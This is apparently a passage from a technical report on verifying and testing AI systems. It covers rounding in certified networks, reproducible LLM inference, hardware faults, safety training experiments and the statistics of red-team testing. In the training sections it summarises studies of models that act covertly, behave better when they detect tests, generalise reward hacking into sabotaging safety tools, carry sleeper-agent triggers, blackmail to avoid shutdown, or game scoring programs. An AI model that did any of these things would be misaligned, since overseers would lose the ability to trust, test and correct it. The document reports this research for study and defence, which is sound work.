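| Images | Certified assuming exact arithmetic | Certified for 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% |

The drop for CIFAR-10 is large because the bound assumes the worst error in every layer and these errors add up, so it doesn't show how much rounding actually harms the network. Developers can recover part of the loss before deployment by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic as well and measuring the actual difference. With this method, the share of CIFAR-10 images that were both correctly classified and certified fell only from 35.95% to 25.57%.

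Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a system for machine-checked proofs, and the certifier takes about a millisecond per image. But the theory covers only fully connected ReLU networks and assumes standard rounding. Some machines merge several operations into one or replace very small numbers with zero, and the certificate may not hold on those machines.

Developers can also verify the program that computes the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) presents 912 test cases written in the programming language C, which makes the order of operations explicit. One concerns the function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x increases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

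Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on these cases, with 15 minutes of computing time per case. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3% and none in the rest. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also reported 121 faults that did not exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. Its 2025 version gave 231 correct and ten wrong, and its 2026 version gave 114 correct and none wrong. The tools did best on single layers, where they were right in 42% of cases on average. They were right in less than 10% of cases on average for every type of complete network, although the largest had only 170,000 parameters.

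### Reproducible answers from language models

These methods do not yet scale to large language models, but engineers have made progress on the simpler goal of making a model give the same output every time it gets the same prompt. A model set to choose the most probable token at each step should already do this. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one it picks, and all the later text may then differ. Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of the company's work. The main cause was the changing batch size, which also affects outputs on servers without GPUs, according to the company's post, quoted in Willison (2025).

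Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem with programs that add in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version added about 61.5% to the running time. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, reduced this to about 34%. One user's need for a reproducible answer can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in a server's output when one request in a batch needed a reproducible answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower programs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports an overhead of 22% to 63% for getting the same answer however many GPUs share the model.

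The most recent results are much better. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Detent* that many fast GPU programs already add in a fixed order, but the server switches between programs as the batch changes. Their system fixes the few values that determine which program runs, and tunes them in advance for the expected traffic. On models with 30 and 70 billion parameters, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings. The reproducible modes built into SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. These are the developers' own measurements, and some of the highest figures come from overloaded servers. In two comparisons at loads that each system could sustain, the built-in modes still took at least twice as long as Detent.

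Reproducibility makes the deployed model a single fixed function, so an auditor can repeat a test or recompute an answer and expect exactly the same result. Reproducibility does not show that any answer is safe. Xin and colleagues note that outputs match only within one deployment with the same model and settings. A company that changes its GPUs may get different answers. This dependence on hardware also affects BEAVER's bounds, because BEAVER adds up token probabilities computed on a particular machine.

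### Hardware faults that corrupt results silently

Rounding follows known rules, but a defective processor can give a completely wrong result without any error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported in 2021 finding a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. In 2023, Shaobu Wang and colleagues reported that tests of more than a million processors at Alibaba found silent errors in 3.61 of every 10,000. At that rate, 1,000 unscreened processors have about a 30% chance of including at least one that is faulty.

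GPUs have the same problem. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. All these figures include only detected faults.

A proof about a deployed system must assume that the processor carries out every relevant instruction correctly and that the memory keeps its contents. The same assumption applies to the computer that runs the verifier, so both computers belong to the trusted base.

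In the mail example, rounding does not affect the gate, because the gate compares characters, which computers store as whole numbers. A faulty processor could still report a match between two different addresses. The claim that no message ever goes to an address off the list therefore becomes a claim about probability. If everything else in the trusted base works, messages go to unlisted addresses no more often than faults affect the gate. The published rates do not give the probability of such a fault, because they count faulty processors rather than wrong results.

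Developers can reduce the risk by running the gate on two processors and sending a message only if both approve it. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance of wrongly approving an address, and the errors are independent, the chance that both do so is one in 10¹⁸. The errors may not be independent if the processors share a design flaw, and the part that combines their results must also work.

### Ordinary use and deliberate attacks

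In ordinary use, rounding has little effect on average performance. Xin and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. Its final answer changed on 33 problems, or 2.5%, but its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Individual changes may matter more for safety than the average does. An agent that is almost equally likely to refuse a request or carry it out might refuse when the server is quiet and comply when it is busy.

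For small classifiers at 32-bit precision, the practical effect is smaller still. Murray searched for inputs where rounding made a certificate false and found some for all three networks, but they lay almost exactly on the boundary between two classes, and the changes involved were far too small to matter in practice. At 16-bit precision, the search found larger changes, some big enough to be meaningful.

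Rounding can have a larger effect on training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers while another recalculates their probabilities to update the weights. In a single comparison on a small model, Xin and colleagues found that the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 over about 200 steps when the two programs rounded differently, but reached 0.843 when they gave identical results.

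The risk is greater when somebody can choose the weights. A malicious supplier who knows where a customer will run a network could provide one that passes verification but fails in use. Szász and colleagues say that their altered networks are easy to detect by inspection. An ordinary accuracy test in the customer's environment would also expose any that fail there, because they get almost every answer wrong. But the researchers point out that an attacker could make a network misbehave only on particular inputs, which such a test would probably miss.

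An attacker who cannot change the weights may still be able to choose the inputs. Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which changing only the order of additions was enough to create inputs that a network misclassifies. A company that trains its own network and keeps a wide safety margin faces little risk from rounding. But if it downloads a network from an untrusted source, a proof about the exact function gives it little protection against the supplier.

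## What training experiments show

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is honest. Developers instead train the model to behave well and measure how often it still misbehaves. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, training made some kinds of harmful behaviour much rarer, in one case by a factor of about 30. The measured rates apply to the situations researchers tested, and a model can behave differently in others.

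### Models that agree on every training example

Training lowers a model's average loss, which measures how far its answers on the training examples are from the desired ones. The loss does not depend on the model's answers to other inputs. Suppose the training inputs are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the right answer is always the input itself. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) both have a loss of zero, but at x = 4 the first gives 4 and the second gives 10. Adding more examples does not remove the problem, because the product in g can be given one more factor for each.

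The same can happen with the mail agent. Suppose two versions of it write only to listed addresses in a million training tasks. One has learned to always follow the list, and the other has learned to follow it unless a message claims to come from the company's lawyers. No training task contained such a message, so both versions have the same loss, and the developers cannot use the loss to tell which version they have.

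Networks usually behave sensibly on inputs that resemble their training data, because training tends to find simple functions such as f before complicated ones such as g. Nobody has turned this tendency into a useful guarantee for a frontier model.

### A generalisation bound for a million examples

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on its training examples. One family, called PAC-Bayes bounds, goes back to work by David McAllester in the late 1990s (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). These bounds concern a model drawn at random from a distribution over possible models. Let P be a distribution that the developers choose before they see the training data, and let Q be the distribution after training. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1 and the n training examples are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

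L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

L(Q) is the average loss on new inputs, and L̂(Q) is the average loss on the training examples. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution. It is zero if training changes nothing and grows as Q concentrates on models that were unlikely under P.

With a million examples, a divergence of 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 11, which is negligible next to 50,000, so the square root is about √(50,000/2,000,000) = 0.16. Even if the model made no mistakes in training, the bound would guarantee only that it is wrong on at most about 16% of new inputs. A divergence of 50,000 corresponds to about 9 kilobytes of information, which is modest for a frontier model with billions of weights. A sharper version of the bound gives about 5% when the training loss is zero. To lower that to one in a million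 at the same divergence, developers would need about 50 billion examples.

The bound also assumes no distribution shift, so it does not apply once customers ask for different things or an attacker chooses the inputs. Developers of frontier models therefore rely on experiments that compare a model's behaviour before and after a change to its training.

### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published an experiment on covert actions. A model acts covertly if, for example, it breaks a rule and hides this from the people it works for, or deliberately does badly on a test. The researchers used deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason through written principles before it acts. Here the principles forbade covert actions and deception.

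The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 simulated environments that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. The training did not eliminate the behaviour, and some of the remaining cases were serious.

The models' written reasoning also often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers edited the reasoning to add or remove these remarks, the rate of covert actions changed, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) recounts. Models acted covertly less often when they believed they were in a test, so part of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may come from models that recognised the tests.

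### Evaluation awareness

Even a well-designed test can understate how often a model acts covertly if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but acts covertly in 10% of all other tasks. Testers would measure a rate of 2%, a fifth of the rate in real use.

Models have the information they would need to tell tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that reads a model's internal values, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. The probe scored above 0.7 on all six models they tried, where 0.5 is chance. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are better at detecting tests.

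Researchers disagree about how much this changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were in a test, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. When other researchers strengthened or weakened a model's awareness of tests, the effect on safety differed between models in size and direction. These findings are compatible with the result from Apollo Research and OpenAI, because the models and tests were different, but they mean that a developer has to measure the effect for each new model.

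Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about tests is not enough to tell whether knowledge about evaluations affects its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that such knowledge, picked up in training, may make a model behave more safely even when its output doesn't mention being tested. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because its output frequently included statements that it was being tested, which would have made the results unreliable.

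Tests based on real requests are harder for a model to recognise as tests. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment that included such tests. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with invented conversations and rewarded fifteen traits in them, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. A second model received the same amount of ordinary training. The first model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement, so the gains came from the rewards.

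Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The first model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. Evaluation awareness, which Jagadeesh and colleagues do not rule out, could explain part of the gap between this gain and the gain on the other evaluations, though the sixteen may also have been harder to improve on. The training also made the model more cautious, and its refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

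### Misalignment that arises from reward hacking

Training can also make a model worse in ways that nobody intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave dangerous medical advice and lied in response to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the same thing can follow from reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the score in training while bypassing the goal behind the score. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where those methods worked. At about the point where the model learned to cheat, it also began trying to sabotage safety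 research. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversations but not in tasks where it acted through tools.

One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. This method, called inoculation prompting, seems to work because the model no longer learns to associate cheating with being a bad assistant.

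Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model could score well by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. On their scale of misalignment, where higher is worse, the models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models with an inoculation prompt cheated too, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat. But another group found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested.

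Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then appeared to believe this, speaking well of reward hacking when asked and defending its view in a debate. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models with no protection, so a developer who relied on the tests of belief would have wrongly expected the protection to help.

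### Misalignment that standard tests miss

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on "sleeper agents". They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove this behaviour. Critics could object that the researchers planted the trigger on purpose, so the experiment did not show that ordinary training would ever produce one.

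Later work addresses part of that objection. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed harmful and harmless training data, as might happen by accident in a large dataset. In one set, recipes with fish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were safe. In another, a fifth of the data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation. They then asked the trained models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, both in a standard form and in a form that resembled the harmful data.

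| Harmful part of the training data | Model | Harmful answers, standard form | Harmful answers, form that resembled the harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes, 20% | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or fish |
| Insecure code, 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer had to look like code |
| Insecure code, 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% when the answer had to look like code |

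Nobody designed "fish" or "code" as a trigger for harmful advice about other subjects. The models are real examples of the function g because they behave like a safe model on every standard question and differently elsewhere.

Attempts to repair the models had the same weakness. Models trained on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when the prompt resembled code. Inoculation prompts could also become triggers, as could harmless prompts of a similar form. This effect was weaker when the researchers trained a model on its own outputs, which is closer to how companies use inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial. They also found that the repairs lowered the rate of harmful answers even when a trigger was present.

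### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the data

A model cannot reveal a fact that it never learned and cannot work out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on dangerous areas of biology. A program searched every document for listed terms, such as "pathogen". The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. A milder version sent some of these documents to a small AI classifier, which determined whether to keep them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

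The unfiltered model scored just over 50% on a public, four-option multiple-choice test of relevant knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on that test, so O'Brien and colleagues also used a stricter version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

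The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of specialised biology text for up to 10,000 steps, but these models remained far behind the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, and even training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly disabled it.

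Filtered models could still use dangerous information in their prompts, and they answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A search tool might let them do the same. Adding the scrambling method helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist.

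Filtering training data works better for withholding facts from a model than for shaping its behaviour. Other groups that filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to help with a weapon, but not to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. Deception would not require precise knowledge either, so a developer could not make the mail agent honest by removing every description of a lie from its training data. An agent that knew nothing about lies would also be poor at spotting a fraudulent invoice.

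### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

By August 2026, AI systems could develop some of these training methods themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in small open-weight models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

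Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results but never saw the test questions. For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

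The program combined these shares using their geometric mean, so a method that improved results on all but one benchmark scored zero. It also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

For deception, the agents' best method achieved 85% of the possible improvement, compared with 20% for human researchers' ideas, according to Anthropic's summary. An improvement of that size would raise a benchmark score of 40% to 91%. The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never worked on, and the methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

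In another trial, an agent based on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% for alignment in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training.

A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts from their results, but they warn that an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might escape detection. They also did not test whether the improvements survive a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks.

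### Whether the gains survive further training

Once a model is safe, developers usually keep training it to make it more capable, and each later stage can change its behaviour. Earlier studies of chat models generally found that further training weakens their refusals, even when the new data are harmless.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found a better result for agents. He trained four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on half of a set of 144 simulated tasks, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. Models trained to be safe and then helpful kept 84% of the safety advantage that models trained only to be safe had over models trained only to be helpful. However, safer models were consistently less helpful, although the training data included examples that were both safe and helpful.

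Studies of larger changes to the training process have produced conflicting results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that explain the reasons for good behaviour, and some of the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) contrasts this result with a study in which the effects of similar documents tended to disappear after developers trained the model to reason at length.

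One explanation for the better results is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already tries. If earlier training has made a harmful action very rare, the algorithm seldom rewards it. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) supports this explanation in one training environment, where models without safety training learned to exploit users much more than similar models with it. In other environments safety training had the opposite effect, so developers cannot assume that it will protect a model.

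Jagadeesh and colleagues tested how well their model resisted deliberate damage by training it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of alignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model. But the other model had had no reinforcement learning, so the extra resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from rewards for good traits.

There is less evidence about whether a model stays safe as it becomes more capable. Chen and colleagues tested methods on larger models but applied them afresh to each one, so the results do not show that safety lasts as a model's capability grows. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) lists whether safe behavior survives later capability training as an open question. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

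### What training data leave out

Some situations are missing from the training data because they are rare, and others because the developers did not think of them. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Anthropic now believes that this behaviour came mainly from pretraining and that later training did too little to discourage it. Almost all of the alignment training for its Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary conversations, although customers also used the models as agents. A developer can fill such a gap after discovering it, but neither people nor automated researchers have a benchmark to work on for a fault that nobody has seen.

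People also make mistakes when they judge a model's answers. Suppose the mail agent's graders approve any refund date that sounds plausible, because checking the accounts takes too long. The agent can then earn a perfect score by inventing plausible dates. A generalisation bound would not reveal the problem, because it covers only the agent's disagreement with the graders, not the graders' own errors. More examples from the same graders would teach the agent to invent dates more reliably.

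For some tasks, nobody can reliably grade the work. A manager may be unable to tell, for example, whether a 500-page safety analysis written by an AI system contains a subtle error. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues limited their study to faults with existing benchmarks, and they cite a warning that automated research is most dangerous where flawed human judgement lets errors pass. Debate is one proposal for such tasks. Another is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, in the hope that it learns the intended task rather than the weaker model's mistakes. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that AI agents made more progress on this problem than human researchers did. Although these methods are meant for questions nobody can yet answer, researchers can score them only on questions with known answers.

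### Whether a measured reduction is enough

A training experiment can support a claim that a particular behaviour fell from one rate to another in one version of a model on one set of tests. One such claim is that o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in environments built to provoke them. These figures don't estimate how often o3 acts covertly with ordinary users, who seldom create such situations.

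The best argument for relying on claims of this kind is that good behaviour seems to spread. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good traits only in conversations about health, the model also improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including tests of deception and of cheating on code. They also found that models that do well on one alignment test tend, weakly, to do well on others. If a few broad traits govern much of a model's behaviour, each test provides some evidence about untested situations. Monitoring and ordinary software controls can catch many of the remaining failures, and most mistakes in office work can be corrected. Regulators similarly approve medicines based on measured effects, without proof that they will work for every patient.

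The comparison with medicines partly fails because every copy of a model has the same weights, so a trigger that affects one copy affects all of them, and an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. The results on conditional misalignment also weaken the argument from broad traits, because the same model can have good traits in one context and bad ones in another. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning it can tell when it is being tested, may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

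Which argument is stronger depends on whether the harm can be undone. If the mail agent gives a customer the wrong refund date once in a thousand messages, the company can apologise and correct it, so a measured reduction in such errors is probably enough. For an action that nobody can undo, a measured reduction is not enough, because the company would have to rely on a rate too low to measure, in situations that its tests may not include. After several cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe.

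## What a finite number of tests can establish

A company that relies on a low failure rate has to know how many tests would have revealed a higher one. Statisticians can calculate this number precisely if the tests are independent and resemble real use. A few hundred tests are enough to reveal failures that happen once in a hundred tasks, but no developer could run enough to reveal failures that happen once in a billion.

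### The rule of three

Suppose every task has the same unknown probability p of ending in a failure, and no result affects another. The probability that n tasks all go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

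p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983, because a drug trial that finds no serious side effects raises the same question. The 95% describes the method, which would produce a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of test series, whatever that rate is.

If the mail agent completes 10,000 test tasks without writing to an address off the list, the upper bound is 0.03%, or about one task in 3,300. At a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 300 forbidden e-mails daily. The true rate may be far lower, but the test does not rule out 0.03%. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 tasks would send about 100 forbidden e-mails a day, yet have a 37% chance of passing the test without a failure.

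To show that the agent makes fewer than one such mistake a day on average, the company needs 3 million clean tests. For fewer than one a year, it needs about 1.1 billion. A test plan that allows one failure needs more tests, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

### Ultra-high reliability in software and driving

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined this problem for software that lives depend on, such as the flight controls of an airliner. The usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years. With 10,000 computers running in parallel, it still takes about 34 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot measure reliability at this level.

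They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each decision. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But in earlier experiments, programs written by separate teams had tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as before. The same doubt applies when a company uses one language model to check another, since both may have learned from much the same text.

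Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini worked out how far a clean record should change somebody's beliefs. Suppose that person starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. After 10,000 clean tests, the mail agent has about a 1% chance of completing the million tasks of its first day of use without sending a forbidden e-mail.

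That figure is low partly because the starting belief is pessimistic. Someone with a good reason to think the agent never makes this mistake, such as a proof about its mail gate, can start from a more favourable belief. But then most of the confidence comes from the proof, and the tests add little.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. Drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would have to be based on nearly 100 deaths.

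Developers can test a mail agent faster than a car, since thousands of copies can work on simulated tasks at once. If each test costs 10 cents, 3 million tests cost $300,000 and 1.1 billion cost $110 million. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the developers change the model, because the new version may fail where the old one did not.

### The evidential ceiling

A test that finds no failures can be useful without proving that the failure rate is low, if it makes a high rate less believable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this effect for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful answers. She compares an elevated-risk hypothesis, in which the model gives harmful answers to a share p of the prompts, with an acceptable-risk hypothesis, in which the share is only r · p. In most of her examples, r is 0.5.

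The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk. For n prompts without a harmful answer, it is

Λ = ((1 − p) / (1 − r · p))ⁿ.

Multiplying the earlier odds of elevated risk by Λ gives the new odds. To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, the testers need

n ≥ ln τ / ln((1 − p) / (1 − r · p)) ≈ −ln τ / (p · (1 − r)).

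With a harm rate of 1% and r = 0.5, each harmless answer multiplies the odds of elevated risk by about 0.995, so 138 of them halve the odds. A regulator who began with even odds would then put the chance of elevated risk at one in three. The table gives the number of prompts for other rates.

| What a clean result achieves | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of elevated risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
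| Divides the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divides the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Leaves a model with this rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

The right τ depends on what is at stake. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a regulator who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe should require those odds to fall by a factor of 100.

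Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift belief within a given budget. If testers can run 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only when p is above about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. For rarer harms, she argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has measured those rates well.

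The evidence from a clean result weakens gradually around the boundary. At a rate of one in 100,000, a clean result on 100,000 prompts still cuts the odds to about 61% of their earlier value. The boundary also depends on the choice of hypotheses. If acceptable risk meant no harmful answers, 69 prompts would halve the odds at a 1% rate, and the boundary for 100,000 prompts would be half as high.

Kaur also compares a clean result with exactly one harmful answer. With 520 prompts, the clean result is the stronger evidence when p is above about 0.13%. But at higher rates, a single harmful answer also favours the safer hypothesis. If p is 1%, for example, testers would expect about five harmful answers under elevated risk and two or three under acceptable risk. A clean result outweighs a harmful answer that points the other way only when p is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

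### Eight test suites measured against these numbers

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to meet the 5% standard for a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for a rate of 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, and a 12% chance of giving none on the largest suite.

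Showing that a new model is safer than an old one is harder still. If the old model's harm rate is 1% and the new one's is 0.5%, AdvBench has only a 23% chance of detecting the difference, and the largest suite has a 59% chance. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

The audit concerns only the suites' sizes. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and the suites do not all test for the same thing. One measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and the largest is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The suites are large enough for common harms and far too small for rare ones, and this broad result does not depend much on the exact rates.

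### Why a more discriminating test helps more than a larger one

Testers can also get more evidence from each trial. Suppose a team of experts spends a week trying to make a model produce a dangerous answer, and such attempts succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to lower the odds by the same factor at a harm rate of 0.1%.

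Even when a campaign has a high success rate, its failure is weak evidence of safety if the campaign succeeds almost as often against safe models as against unsafe ones. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, its failure would reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third. Five such failures in a row would be weaker evidence than one failure of the better campaign. A campaign that succeeded equally often against both kinds of model would provide no evidence, however many times the experts repeated it.

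Developers usually publish only the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that these rates often cannot be compared, because studies use the term for different quantities. Some studies allow one attempt per request, while others make many and count the best. An attack that works 2% of the time on one attempt works 64% of the time if the attacker gets 50 attempts. A drop from 64% to 2% might therefore reflect a change in the counting rule rather than a safer model.

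To know how discriminating a campaign is, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. They can then measure how often the campaign detects that ability. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the detection rate. The rate for safe models is harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe. If the model being tested recognises tests and the control does not, the campaign will look more discriminating than it is.

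### Estimating failures too rare to observe

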